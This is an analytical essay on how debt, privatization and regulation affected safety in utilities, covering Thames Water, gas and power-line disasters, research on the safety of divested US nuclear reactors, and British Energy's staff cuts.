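Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people, had almost no debt when it was privatized in 1989 and now owes about £20 billion. Much of the increase came between 2006 and 2017, when a consortium managed by the Australian bank Macquarie owned the company and took large dividends. Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) attributes the company's crisis to successive owners that did not invest enough in its ageing infrastructure.

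Debt on this scale can make a worthwhile repair unprofitable for shareholders. Suppose a company is worth £16 billion and owes £20 billion. If its shareholders paid £100 million for repairs that prevented £150 million of future fines, the company's value would rise to £16.15 billion, but the lenders would still have a claim on all of it. The shareholders would lose their £100 million, so they would refuse to pay. Economists call this debt overhang. It differs from ordinary cost-cutting because the repair would benefit the company as a whole.

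Debt also weakens enforcement. Thames needs new money from its creditors, who are less willing to lend if it will go to fines. In April 2026, City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* described plans for Ofwat, the industry's price regulator, to accept promises of repairs instead of new fines until 2030. Ofwat and the creditors were also renegotiating targets for pollution and leakage. The Environment Agency would still have been able to prosecute.

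There is a good argument for such a deal, since a fine takes money that a struggling company could spend on its sewers. But if a company can escape fines by borrowing too much, other owners have less reason to keep debt low. The creditors would at least bear some of the losses. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* describes their final plan, under which they would write off £6.4 billion, invest £3.5 billion in shares and lend at least another £6.5 billion. They would also set aside £1.47 billion to fix problems, take no dividends for almost a decade and let the government veto major asset sales. In return, regulators would waive certain penalties for a time. At the start of December 2026, Ofwat was still reviewing the plan.

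If it fails, Thames may enter special administration, in which administrators keep an insolvent company's services running. A parliamentary committee has already opposed the creditors' takeover, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make public ownership possible. Defra's *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed* sets out the government's plan to remove a limit in the 1989 law that stops it from owning more than 1 to 3 percent of each company. Burnham does not intend to nationalize the whole industry. The government's preliminary estimate of the cost of doing so is £100 billion, according to UA.News' *Details of England's water sector reform expected in 2027*, which summarizes a Politico report.

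Hardy (2025) told Parliament in *Water Company Performance Reports* that the government would put economic and environmental regulation under a single regulator. At present, one body limits what Thames can charge, and another penalizes it for pollution that it might need higher charges to prevent. A single regulator could weigh the effect on customers' bills against the need to prevent pollution, but it could also face more pressure to excuse pollution by a company it wants to keep solvent.

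### Gas and electricity injuries

The government sold British Gas in 1986 and the regional electricity companies of England and Wales in 1990. In 1996 the consultancy National Economic Research Associates studied gas explosions and electrical injuries in Britain. Neglected pipes can take decades to fail, so a study done so soon after the sales could reveal a sudden decline in safety but not a slow one. The review *Profits before people*, which included gas and electricity companies, found no robust evidence of more injuries.

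National totals are not a very good test of the companies' safety. Faulty boilers and heaters cause most gas deaths in Britain, usually through carbon monoxide, and many electrical injuries come from wiring or appliances in people's homes. The network companies own none of this equipment. A study would need to count gas main explosions and power line injuries separately from the rest, and there are few of either.

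Gas mains have caused fatal explosions under both public and private ownership. In January 1985, when British Gas was still state-owned, gas from a cracked iron main exploded under a block of flats in Putney, London, and killed eight people. In December 1999, gas from a corroded main exploded in Larkhall, Scotland, destroying a house and killing a family of four. The private pipeline company Transco had inaccurate records of the main, and in 2005 a court fined it £15 million. As at Hatfield, the company lacked reliable information about old equipment it was responsible for.

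After Larkhall, the Health and Safety Executive required Transco to replace all iron gas mains within 30 metres of buildings over 30 years. The economic regulator let the company recover the cost from its customers, which removed much of the financial reason to delay the work. Inspectors could measure progress by the kilometres of pipe replaced rather than by the number of explosions.

### Power lines and the 2009 fires in Victoria

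The state of Victoria split up its publicly owned electricity commission in the early 1990s and sold the local distribution companies in 1995. On 7 February 2009, a day of extreme heat and wind, fires killed 173 people. A royal commission linked five of the major fires to electrical equipment failures. The worst of these, the Kilmore East fire, killed 119 people. A power line owned by the distributor SP AusNet broke there after years of vibration had weakened it next to a badly fitted part. An inspector had examined the line about a year earlier and had not reported the fault.

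The line was 43 years old, and the state had owned it for about 29 of those years. The private owners therefore inherited old equipment and were responsible for finding out whether it was still safe. SP AusNet was also an unusual private company, because 51 percent of its shares belonged to Singapore Power, which the government of Singapore owned.

The commission found that the age of the equipment contributed to three of the five fires, including the one at Kilmore East. It did not attribute the fires to private ownership or recommend returning the lines to the state. But it criticized the system of economic regulation, which it thought favoured the existing network and made it hard for companies to make major changes. It recommended inspecting lines every three years instead of every five, and gradually replacing the most dangerous types of rural line with insulated or underground cables.

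Private ownership could still have played some part. Victoria's regulator set each distributor's revenue for five years at a time, so a company could keep some of what it saved by spending less than expected. But the commission had stronger evidence of weak inspection and of a regulator that did not provide for large-scale replacement, and both problems can also occur under state ownership. State-owned power lines had also started major fires in Victoria in 1977 and 1983.

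In 2014 SP AusNet, its inspection contractor and several state bodies agreed to pay almost A$500 million to victims of the Kilmore East fire, without admitting liability. Insurance covered most of SP AusNet's share. Such cover weakens a company's financial reason to prevent disasters, unless the insurer checks its maintenance or raises its premiums.

Victoria later gave distributors a direct incentive to prevent fires. At first the scheme rewarded a company with A$25,000 for each fire below a target and penalized it by the same amount for each fire above. That treated a small fire on a wet day in town the same as a fire in dry forest during a heatwave. The government then changed the scheme so that fires count for more on dangerous days and in dangerous places. Simple counts of broken rails have the same flaw, which a regulator can correct if it knows which events are likely to become disasters.

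### Why the results differ

People can notice bad tap water more easily than a neglected sewer. English companies take most of the official samples themselves, both of drinking water and at sewage works, so independent sampling cannot explain why drinking water improved so much more than sewage treatment. But customers complain when their water is brown, and doctors report outbreaks of infection. A company that falsified its drinking-water tests would risk exposure within days, whereas Southern Water misled regulators about its sewage for years. Pipes are even harder to check, and LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal* quotes Thames Water as saying that about 95 percent of its leakage comes from pipes hidden under the streets.

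This fits the theory that private owners cut quality where nobody can verify it. However, a public owner can neglect the same things, because voters can't see what is underground either. Public owners can also neglect visible problems. Untreated sewage was visible on British beaches in the 1980s, and the state left much of it there for decades because treatment was expensive.

It also matters whether a company has to expand its network or maintain an old one. Each new connection in Buenos Aires brought in a paying customer and was easy for the regulator to count. In England, Ofwat's price controls let companies earn a return on the value of their assets, and for many years this made building new equipment more profitable than maintaining what they had. Ofwat tried to correct the bias in 2015 by treating both kinds of spending alike. English companies have recently replaced less than half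 a percent of their water mains each year, a rate at which the average main would have to last more than 200 years.

Debt can then undo the gains, including those in Argentina. The company that held the Buenos Aires water concession had borrowed heavily in dollars but collected its bills in pesos. When the peso collapsed in 2002, the company's debts roughly tripled in local currency, while its income stayed the same because the government froze water prices. It fell behind on its investment, and in 2006 the government cancelled the contract and gave the service to a new state-controlled company. Galiani and colleagues' data ended in the 1990s, before the collapse. Their study is strong evidence that a private company can save lives while it has the money and the obligation to invest, but it covers less than ten years of a contract meant to last thirty.

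## Did US nuclear plants become less safe after they were sold?

American nuclear plants probably did not become less safe after utilities sold them. The sold reactors ran for more of the year. They had no more emergency shutdowns than unsold reactors, and perhaps had fewer. Economists disagree about whether safety improved, and the operating records can't show whether a catastrophic accident became more or less likely.

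### Who bought the reactors

At the end of 1998 traditional utilities still owned every American reactor, and most owned only one or two. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, count 48 divestitures among the 103 reactors they studied, 36 between July 1999 and November 2002 and 12 between 2004 and 2007. By 2009 three companies, Entergy, Exelon and NextEra, operated about a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

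In some of these transactions, utilities such as Commonwealth Edison in Illinois transferred their reactors to a sister company under the same parent rather than selling them to outsiders. The reactors then earned market prices, although the same shareholders ultimately owned them.

States largely decided which reactors changed hands. In almost every state that deregulated its electricity market, the utilities divested all their reactors, and in most other states they kept them all. Michigan was the only state where some reactors changed hands and others did not. Earlier research found that liberal politics and high electricity prices best predicted deregulation, so it is less likely that buyers simply picked the reactors that were about to improve.

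Many states had tried to reward good performance while leaving reactors with their utilities, so the unsold reactors are not a pure example of cost-plus pricing. At the end of 1990, 60 reactors in 16 states were under some form of incentive regulation. From 1988, for example, the owner of Diablo Canyon in California received a fixed rate for each kilowatt-hour the plant generated, and the plant's output rose substantially. Such schemes had mixed success, but Diablo Canyon suggests that a government can make outages expensive for a utility without making it sell the plant.

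### Why the sold reactors produced more electricity

Davis and Wolfram used monthly data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate this equation:

*Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢₜ + β₂Xᵢₜ + δᵢ + ωₜ + εᵢₜ*

*Y* is the electricity that reactor *i* generated in month *t*, as a percentage of what it could have generated at its design capacity. *D* is 0 before the reactor's divestiture and 1 afterwards, so *β₁* is the estimated effect of divestiture. *X* allows for the reactor's age, *δ* for lasting differences between reactors, and *ω* for anything that affected all reactors in the same month. *ε* is the variation that remains.

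They found that divestiture raised output by about 10 percentage points, mainly because outages were fewer and shorter. The gain was largest in May and November, when many reactors shut down to refuel. Some owners also carried out uprates, which are modifications that let a reactor produce more power, with the regulator's permission. *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity* (Lei, Tsai and Kleit, 2017) found that deregulated owners invested more in uprates.

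The estimated gain shrank somewhat but remained large when Davis and Wolfram excluded long outages. They were testing whether part of the gain was a recovery from a bad period. Ten reactors had outages of a year or more in 1996–98, and owners later divested seven of them. These reactors might have improved under any owner once the repairs were finished. The estimate also hardly changed when Davis and Wolfram left out the whole Northeast, which had more than half of the divested reactors.

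*Electricity Market Deregulation (2019)* confirmed the effect on output with additional years of data. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the analysis to almost all the world's nuclear plants and found large improvements in reliability after the same reform in the United States and Canada, but small ones or none elsewhere. Benson hypothesizes that reform helps most when the owner keeps the extra revenue and the savings.

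Larger fleets explain only a small part of the American gain. A company with many reactors can employ its own specialists and spread good practices among its plants. Davis and Wolfram estimate that each additional reactor a company operated raised output at its other reactors by 0.48 percentage points. The average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors before the sales and more than six by 2009. At that rate, consolidation would have added roughly two points. The estimate is imprecise, but consolidation also seems to have helped reactors that stayed with utilities.

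The new owners also employed fewer people. At the six divested plants with available data, employment fell by an average of 18 percent between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 utility plants. Six plants are too few for a reliable comparison, and the figures do not separate maintenance workers from office staff. Still, people worried about this kind of cut when the sales began.

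Running the reactors more brought in far more money than cutting staff. By Davis and Wolfram's figures, a wage bill 15 percent lower would save a typical plant about $12 million a year. If the plant had two 1,000-megawatt reactors, running them 10.2 percentage points more of the time would bring in about $107 million a year, at the typical wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour. A staff cut that saved the whole $12 million would therefore have lost money if it caused even five extra days of outage at each reactor.

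### When should more running time make a reactor safer?

A reactor can run for longer because its equipment fails less often, which is good for safety, or because its owner keeps it running when it should be shut for repairs, which is dangerous. We can't predict from economic theory alone which will happen.

Hausman addressed this with a model in which the owner chooses how much maintenance to do, and showed the conditions under which deregulation should improve safety. A simpler calculation gives the main idea. Suppose an owner spends *m* on maintenance, and this determines the probability *p(m)* of an outage that would cost *L* in lost revenue. The owner pays a share *a* of the maintenance and bears a share *b* of the lost revenue, while customers pay the rest. It then minimizes

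*a·m + b·p(m)·L*

and stops adding maintenance when the expected revenue saved by one more dollar, *−p′(m)L*, has fallen to *a/b*.

Suppose a utility pays 40 cents of each extra dollar of maintenance and bears 10 cents of each dollar of lost revenue. It will stop when one more dollar of maintenance would prevent less than $4 of expected losses. After a sale, the new owner bears both costs in full, so it continues until the last dollar prevents only $1 of losses. It therefore does more maintenance. If the utility's two shares were the other way round, it would continue until the last dollar prevented only 25 cents of losses, and a sale would lead to less maintenance. (These shares are invented.)

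The actual shares probably depended on the kind of work. Davis and Wolfram explain that when a utility's reactor was offline, the utility ran more expensive power stations and customers' rates rose to cover the cost. Regulators could have refused to allow this but rarely did. A utility therefore bore little of the cost of an outage, so a sale would be good for routine maintenance.

Utilities earned a return on approved capital investments, so they had a reason to replace major equipment even when doing so did little for reliability. Merchant owners had no such guarantee, so a sale could delay expensive replacements even if it improved routine maintenance. Measures such as the number of emergency shutdowns would probably improve in the first few years, while any harm from older equipment might take much longer to appear.

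Market prices also make some maintenance more expensive, because workers can do it only while the reactor is shut down. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $53,000 an hour in revenue, after fuel costs, while it is offline. The average American refuelling outage fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 days in 2017, according to Benson. Good planning could shorten outages this much without skipping any work, but a shorter outage also leaves less time to investigate an unexpected fault.

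### Hausman's safety results

Hausman compared divested reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, and allowed for differences in their size and technology. All four of her safety measures improved at the divested reactors relative to the others:

| Measure | What it counts | Why a fall might not mean less risk of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned shutdowns or power changes that indicate a malfunction | An owner can sometimes keep running with a fault |
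| Fires | Fires at the plant | Many fires are far from safety equipment |
| Escalated enforcement | The regulator's formal action over more serious violations | The number depends on how inspectors look and judge |
| Worker radiation | The dose that employees receive | Workers receive most of it during outages, which became shorter |

The improvement in initiating events is the most useful of these results because these events are the closest measure of the reactor's own reliability. A reactor that runs more has more opportunities for an emergency shutdown, so if the number of shutdowns stays the same, its rate per hour of operation has fallen.

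Lower radiation doses benefit workers whatever the cause, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of accidents. Doses could fall because workers finished the same repairs more efficiently, or because they did fewer repairs.

Hausman says her estimates are noisy because unsafe events are uncommon. Their direction was the same in several versions of her analysis, so it is less likely to depend on one choice of method. But those versions use much the same events, so their agreement does little to rule out chance. The evidence supports her 2011 conclusion, that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved, better than her stronger 2014 conclusion that it improved.

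In their 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram examined scrams, automatic emergency shutdowns in which a safety system suddenly inserts the control rods to stop the reactor. American reactors had 831 scrams from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Divestiture and consolidation were associated with fewer scrams, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.09). They could still reject an increase in scrams of more than 5 percent.

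Together, those two results imply an estimated fall in scrams of about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 70 percent fewer scrams to 5 percent more. This is good evidence against a substantial increase but much weaker evidence of an improvement. The scram data also begin only in 1999, the year of the first sale, so they provide little information about how the divested reactors performed before they were sold.

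### Do the results survive replication?

Lei and Tsai repeated Hausman's analysis of initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) and reported several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. After they corrected these problems, the effect of divestiture was much smaller and less statistically significant. It became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008, and also when they excluded only 2008 and 2009.

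The result of any such study could depend on which events it counts and how it treats long outages. Lei and Tsai count only emergency shutdowns, but a study could also include other unplanned changes in power. Long outages matter because a reactor that is already shut cannot have an emergency shutdown. Most of the reactors with very long outages in 1996–98 were later divested, so their counts before the sale may look misleadingly good, which would make it harder to find an improvement afterwards.

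Using only data from before 2008 might remove the effect simply by making the estimate less precise. If the full data end in 2009, the last two years contain about a quarter of all the reactor-years after divestiture. Losing them would widen the margin of error by about 16 percent, enough to make a barely significant result insignificant.

The other test is harder to explain this way. It leaves out only 2008 and 2009, and presumably keeps later years, since otherwise it would be the same as the first test. If better management had made the reactors safer, the benefit should also have appeared in those later years. Because the result depends on 2008 and 2009, it may reflect good luck at the sold reactors in those years or bad luck at the unsold ones.

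Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same issue. The dispute is about initiating events, so it has little effect on her findings on fires, enforcement and radiation. But those three measures are less closely linked to the risk of a serious accident, and they cannot replace a robust result on shutdowns.

It is therefore uncertain whether divestiture made reactors safer, but there is stronger evidence that it did not make them much less safe. Lei and Tsai still found an improvement, though a smaller one, and Davis and Wolfram's estimate for scrams is in the same direction as Hausman's. However, these studies cover many of the same reactors and years, including 2008 and 2009, so they are not independent confirmation. The increase in output is much better established than either claim about safety.

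### Emergency shutdowns caused by the power grid

A problem on the grid can cause an emergency shutdown even if the owner has maintained the reactor perfectly. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needs electricity from the grid to run its cooling pumps. If the grid fails, the plant must rely on emergency generators. Losing both supplies led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

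Electricity markets changed how the grid worked, as independent organizations took over its operation in many regions and more power began to travel longer distances. Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examined grid problems from 1990 to 2011 that caused a reactor to shut down or lose its outside power supply. It modeled each reactor's risk of such a problem over time and found that the risk rose significantly after a region restructured its market.

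The increase came mainly from unexpected disturbances related to the new way of operating the grid. Tsai found no rise in problems from broken transmission equipment or human error, so the results do not suggest that companies had neglected their power lines. The risk rose especially in summer, when the grid is under more strain.

A few large events could have strongly influenced this result. The blackout of 14 August 2003 shut down nine American reactors at once, mostly in regions with restructured markets. Treating those shutdowns as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate how much is known. But even one such event shows that reorganizing an industry can create a danger that the reactor's owner does not control. That danger would also affect a reactor that was never sold if its utility joined the new market.

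Hausman's comparison could capture this effect, since it includes emergency shutdowns from any cause. But better maintenance might have reduced shutdowns from faults inside the plant while changes to the grid increased shutdowns from faults outside it. The total could then stay the same even though the loss of outside power, which is more relevant to a meltdown, had become more likely.

### What happened when plants became unprofitable

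Hausman studied a period that was mostly good for merchant reactors. Gas prices, which largely determined the price of electricity, fell sharply after 2008, and merchant owners began closing reactors, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 2013 and Vermont Yankee in 2014. Hausman had warned that owners might skip repairs in this situation.

Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, looks like a plant that became less safe after it was sold. Entergy bought it in July 1999, in the first of the sales. In September 2015, after repeated equipment problems and unplanned shutdowns, the NRC put Pilgrim in the lowest safety category for plants still allowed to operate. The next month, Entergy announced that it would close the plant by June 2019. In December 2016, the NRC accidentally released an email in which an inspection leader described the staff as overwhelmed by running the plant.

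Poor prospects may have contributed to the problems at Pilgrim, but Entergy's announcement could not have caused the earlier ones. Entergy's Arkansas Nuclear One, which was not a merchant plant and remained under traditional price regulation, entered the same safety category in March 2015. This suggests weaknesses in how Entergy managed its plants, in addition to any effect of market prices.

Pilgrim also supports Hausman's argument that the regulator matters most near the end of a plant's life. The NRC carried out extra inspections, made Entergy complete a long list of improvements, and returned the plant to normal oversight in March 2019, less than three months before it closed. Entergy would have had little commercial reason to finish the improvements if the NRC had not required them.

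### Subsidies and restarts

Threatened closures led several states to subsidize existing reactors, as the Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* recounts. New York and Illinois adopted the first large programmes in 2016. Congress added a national tax credit in 2022, which pays most reactors up to $15 per megawatt-hour when electricity prices are low and less as prices rise.

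How a government pays the subsidy affects the owner's reasons to maintain the plant. A fixed annual payment would keep the company solvent, but the company would receive the same amount during an outage. The federal credit depends on how much electricity the reactor generates. At a market price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the credit would be about $11. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $34,000 for each hour offline, after fuel costs, compared with $23,000 without the credit. The credit therefore gives the owner a stronger reason to prevent breakdowns, and it makes the plant more likely to have future profits worth protecting. But it also gives the owner another reason to postpone a shutdown when a fault has not yet stopped the reactor.

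Closed plants are a harder case. The company that dismantles one typically pays for the work from a fund that customers built up over decades and, as with a fixed-price contract, may profit if the work costs less than expected. It also has no electricity revenue to lose in an outage. The Washington Post's *The dangerous business of dismantling America’s aging nuclear plants* examined Oyster Creek in New Jersey, which Exelon closed in 2018 and sold to Holtec. The NRC documented at least nine violations in about the first three years under Holtec, at least as many as in Exelon's last ten years.

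The violations included falsified records of weapons inspections. A Holtec spokesman said the incidents did not reflect the company's culture. Dismantling a plant involves different work from running one, so the two counts do not show that Holtec was a worse operator than Exelon. But the comparison fits the concern that financial incentives for care weaken once a plant stops earning money.

Some owners now want to reopen closed reactors because demand for electricity is rising. Holtec bought the Palisades plant in Michigan in 2022, after Entergy shut it down, and then decided to restart it instead of dismantling it. In 2024 inspectors found cracks in many tubes in its steam generators, which use heat from the reactor's water to make the steam that drives the turbine. Holtec repaired damaged tubes by lining them with metal sleeves.

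An owner that expects to close a plant has little reason to replace an ageing steam generator, or to preserve it carefully after the closure. The cracked steam generator tubes at Palisades illustrate how a closure can complicate a later restart. They do not establish that Entergy neglected the equipment, since such tubes also crack with age. In August 2025 the NRC allowed the plant to return from decommissioning to operating status, a step towards running the reactor again.

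Other planned restarts come with long contracts. In 2024 Constellation, which had taken over Exelon's reactors, announced a plan to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell its power to Microsoft for 20 years. NextEra made a similar agreement with Google in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. A 20-year contract gives an owner more reason to maintain its equipment than a few years of uncertain prices do, if the buyer pays only for electricity that the plant delivers. None of this evidence yet shows how safely a restarted reactor runs over many years.

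### A weaker regulator would change the incentives

Owners that expected the NRC to shut down reactors over safety problems had a strong financial reason to correct hidden faults, even faults that would not have stopped a reactor by themselves. Market prices alone would not have given them this reason. In the mid-1990s, under a new chair, Shirley Jackson, NRC inspectors identified dozens of problems at several reactors, and some of these led to shutdowns of a year or more. If electricity sold for $60 per megawatt-hour, a year offline would cost the owner of a 1,000-megawatt merchant reactor about $460 million in lost revenue, after subtracting fuel costs.

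Hausman's results therefore apply to reactors under strict inspection, and do not show that owners would have behaved as well without it.

The federal government has begun to change that oversight. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026 and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also called for reducing "unnecessary burdens" in the NRC's system for inspecting and rating operating reactors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which raised concerns about the agency's independence from the White House.

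Some of these changes could be harmless. Inspectors can spend less time on paperwork that has little to do with accidents and more on dangerous equipment. A company may also delay useful improvements if approval takes too long. Whether the new rules weaken safety depends on which inspections the NRC drops and whether it still orders plants to shut down when it finds a serious problem.

The order also gives the regulator at most 18 months to decide whether to license a new reactor. *Uranium Triangle (2022)* found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to approve went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences between reactors. Longer reviews might have given the regulator time to find design flaws, or they might have delayed some reactors until better equipment was available. The finding is less relevant to reactors already in operation,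 including all those that changed owners.

If Hausman is right that the regulator matters, looser oversight should reduce safety more at merchant reactors than at price-regulated ones. Both would face fewer inspections, but merchant owners would keep more of the money they saved. Researchers could test this by comparing how safety changes in the two groups after the new rules take effect. They should rely more on emergency shutdowns and losses of outside power than on enforcement actions, because a regulator that inspects less will probably record fewer violations even if the plants become more dangerous.

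## When did cost-cutting weaken safety at nuclear plants?

Cost-cutting weakened safety at British Energy in the late 1990s and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut before 1996. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, managers who wanted to keep the reactor running let acid eat most of the way through its steel lid before anyone noticed in 2002. None of these failures harmed the public. These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often cost-cutting is dangerous. But British Energy and Davis-Besse both had good operating records at the time, so they help show what such records can miss.

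### British Energy's operating record

The sale of British Energy in July 1996 is the only large sale of state-owned reactors to private investors. The company had 15 reactors at eight stations. All except Sizewell B were advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design.

The reactors had improved a lot before the sale. According to the NRC's 2001 report, the state-owned company Nuclear Electric raised its trading income by more than £600 million between 1990 and 1995 and cut its operating costs by £100 million. It was already selling into a competitive market, although a levy on electricity from fossil fuels at first provided over half its revenue. The government had left the nuclear stations out of the first electricity privatizations because it doubted they could cover their costs, and the manager of Sizewell B said this had motivated managers to do better.

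The improvement continued under private owners. The stations produced more electricity in 1998–99 than ever before, the cost per unit fell, and pre-tax profit rose by 56 percent. The Sizewell manager said unplanned outages had become so expensive that he would rather finish a repair slowly than hurry to restart. A researcher who toured the plant in July 1999 saw no sign of delayed maintenance, though the reactor was only about four years old.

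The safety statistics were less informative, because they were compatible with safety getting slightly better or slightly worse. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 2.8 to 2.7 per 7,000 operating hours between 1996–97 and 1997–98. If each of the 15 reactors ran for about 7,000 hours a year, the number fell from about 42 to about 40, which could easily be chance. Over the same period, reportable abnormal events rose from 3.9 to 5.8 per station, but the company thought its staff had become more willing to report problems.

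### The staff cuts and the audit

Before the sale, the operating companies assured the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), which licensed nuclear sites, that they would change as little as possible. The NII granted new licences partly on that basis. Three months after the sale, both of British Energy's operating subsidiaries began large programmes of staff cuts. British Energy wanted to cut its workforce by a quarter, and a minister said it had cut just over 1,000 jobs by January 2000 (Hansard, 2000).

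British Energy said that staffing at the stations had hardly changed. The cuts fell mainly on the central engineers who analysed safety problems and advised the stations. A reactor can run well for years without some of these people. For example, advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores of graphite bricks that nobody can replace, but British Energy's English subsidiary was down to one graphite specialist before managers decided to spread the knowledge to others. Losing that specialist would not have shut down a reactor within a month, but it would have made it harder to judge how long the reactors could safely run. Cracks in the graphite later helped to close some of the stations.

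The NII became concerned when the companies' safety reviews got worse and promised improvements fell behind schedule. British Energy then asked to combine the technical teams of its two subsidiaries, and the NII would not agree until it had audited both. Its inspectors interviewed more than 250 people in 1999. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American group opposed to nuclear power, later sent the audit to the NRC because a company half-owned by British Energy was trying to buy reactors in the United States.

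The inspectors found that staff at every level were committed to safety and that the experienced engineers were highly competent. Managers had delayed profitable work to finish safety projects, and the inspectors saw no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns. Some managers had also persuaded the company to make smaller cuts in their departments.

But the English subsidiary had planned to employ fewer people because it expected less work. The work did not decrease, and the company cut the jobs anyway. It filled the gaps with contractors, including some people who had just left, and the remaining engineers had to supervise them on top of their own jobs. Some worked long hours that the company's records did not show.

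The Scottish subsidiary did wait for its planned work to fall before letting staff go, but it underestimated how much new work would arise. It relied even more heavily on contractors, and in at least one technical area it had no qualified person on staff or under contract.

Both companies had procedures that should have prevented this by requiring managers to meet certain conditions before an employee left, such as training a replacement. But "provide a trained replacement" sometimes became "provide training", which a manager could promise to do later. The inspectors also found that managers had signed some approvals after the employee had left. Neither company had clearly defined the minimum expertise it needed, so neither could know when to stop cutting staff.

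The NII told both companies to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts of future work were reliable. It judged that the problems were serious in the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations. When a draft of the audit leaked, Nuclear Engineering International quoted the NII's explanation for acting early: "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late."

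British Energy replied that it had reviewed its future work carefully but had badly underestimated the engineering needed for safety reviews of its older reactors. By the time it realized this, many of the departing employees had found other jobs, and it felt bound to honour their severance agreements. It also argued that contractors brought useful experience from other plants. The underestimate explains how the shortage arose, but a company that cannot forecast its workload has good reason to keep spare engineers.

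### Was private ownership to blame?

Private ownership probably affected the timing, since the new programmes began so soon after the sale. But the state-owned companies had already cut jobs while preparing for the sale. A month before it, an MP asked about a shortage of qualified staff and the use of contractors at Torness in Scotland (Hansard, 1996). The minister acknowledged that the NII had raised apparent discrepancies in the operator's proposals for changing maintenance there.

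The best explanation is competition combined with poor management. British Energy expected electricity prices to fall, and a state-owned company in the same market would also have wanted to cut costs. But neither competition nor private ownership required managers to let people go before replacing their skills. Laurence Williams, the chief nuclear inspector, told a parliamentary committee that he had seen "no significant difference yet" in how public and private operators responded to regulation, according to the environmental news site edie. He worried about pressure to cut staff under either kind of owner, and the NII had found similar problems at state-owned sites.

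### The licence condition on organizational change

British nuclear operators already had to justify changes to their equipment. Between the audit and its publication in January 2000, the NII introduced licence condition 36, which extended this principle to staffing and organization. An operator must establish which roles and skills it needs to run the site safely. Before it makes a change that could affect safety, such as cutting posts, merging departments or replacing employees with contractors, it must assess the risks and document why the change is safe. The NII can order the operator to halt the change, and breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence.

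The main question about a job cut is whether it would remove someone whose safety role the operator still needs. Contractors can do some of the work, but the operator must remain what the NII calls an "intelligent customer", meaning that its own employees must understand the plant well enough to specify the work, supervise it and recognize bad advice. Railtrack lacked this ability before Hatfield.

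The condition does not set a minimum number of employees. The operator has to work that out, so inspectors still need to check its reasoning and whether it follows its own procedure, since British Energy's earlier procedure also looked acceptable on paper. Reviewing a cut in advance helps because lost expertise may take years to cause a problem, and by then the company may not be able to hire people who have it.

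Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reports that the audit of British Energy led to 103 recommendations, and that the NII refused to let the company cut more safety-related staff until it had dealt with the findings satisfactorily. The NII did not expect the company to complete all the recommendations until well into 2002.

### The rescue of British Energy and its sale to EDF

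By then British Energy was running out of money. When Britain introduced a new wholesale electricity market in 2001, the government expected prices to fall by at least 10–15 percent. They fell to about 40 percent below their level in the old market, according to the National Audit Office (2004), which examines public spending for Parliament. British Energy could have survived the fall the government expected, but it could not cut its costs enough to survive this one. The price it paid for reprocessing its fuel did not fall with the price of electricity, because contracts it had signed in 1997 linked that price to general inflation.

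British Energy asked the government for help on 5 September 2002. The National Audit Office's *The Restructuring of British Energy* (2006) explains that ministers acted to protect electricity supplies and maintain nuclear safety. They lent the company money, and under a restructuring completed in 2005 the state took on much of the responsibility for the company's spent fuel and for dismantling its reactors. Creditors exchanged their claims for new shares and bonds, and the original shareholders kept almost nothing.

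The government knew when it sold British Energy that taxpayers might have to pay these costs. But the National Audit Office's *Risk management the nuclear liabilities of British Energy plc* found that the government did little to monitor the risk while the company seemed successful. The safety regulator had relied on the trade department's assurances about the company's finances when issuing the new licences.

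The company had also set aside only about $200 million to dismantle all 15 reactors, because it planned to wait roughly 120 years. As a hypothetical example, a fund that earns 3 percent a year above inflation would need £29 million today to pay for £1 billion of work in 120 years. A long delay therefore makes the amount needed today very small, but only if the fund earns the expected return and somebody is still there to do the work.

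British Energy's output also fell after 1999, and managers later blamed this partly on years of underinvestment in the plants. A study that ended in 1999 would have recorded only the improvement. In January 2009 EDF, a company owned mostly by the French government, bought British Energy for about £12.5 billion. Private investors had therefore controlled Britain's newer reactors for less than 13 years.

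### Millstone and the expectation of competition

Northeast Utilities, the investor-owned company that operated Millstone's three reactors, adopted its cost-cutting strategy while its prices were regulated, long before Connecticut opened its electricity market. MacAvoy and Rosenthal write in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* that the company set out in the mid-1980s to become New England's low-cost supplier in preparation for deregulation. Its nuclear plants were expensive, so it reduced spending on them for a decade, despite growing resistance from employees and the public.

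The savings did not last. A 1998 report by Congress's investigators, which the NRC's researchers quote, found that managers had postponed maintenance and let a backlog of problems grow. The repairs eventually cost several hundred million dollars.

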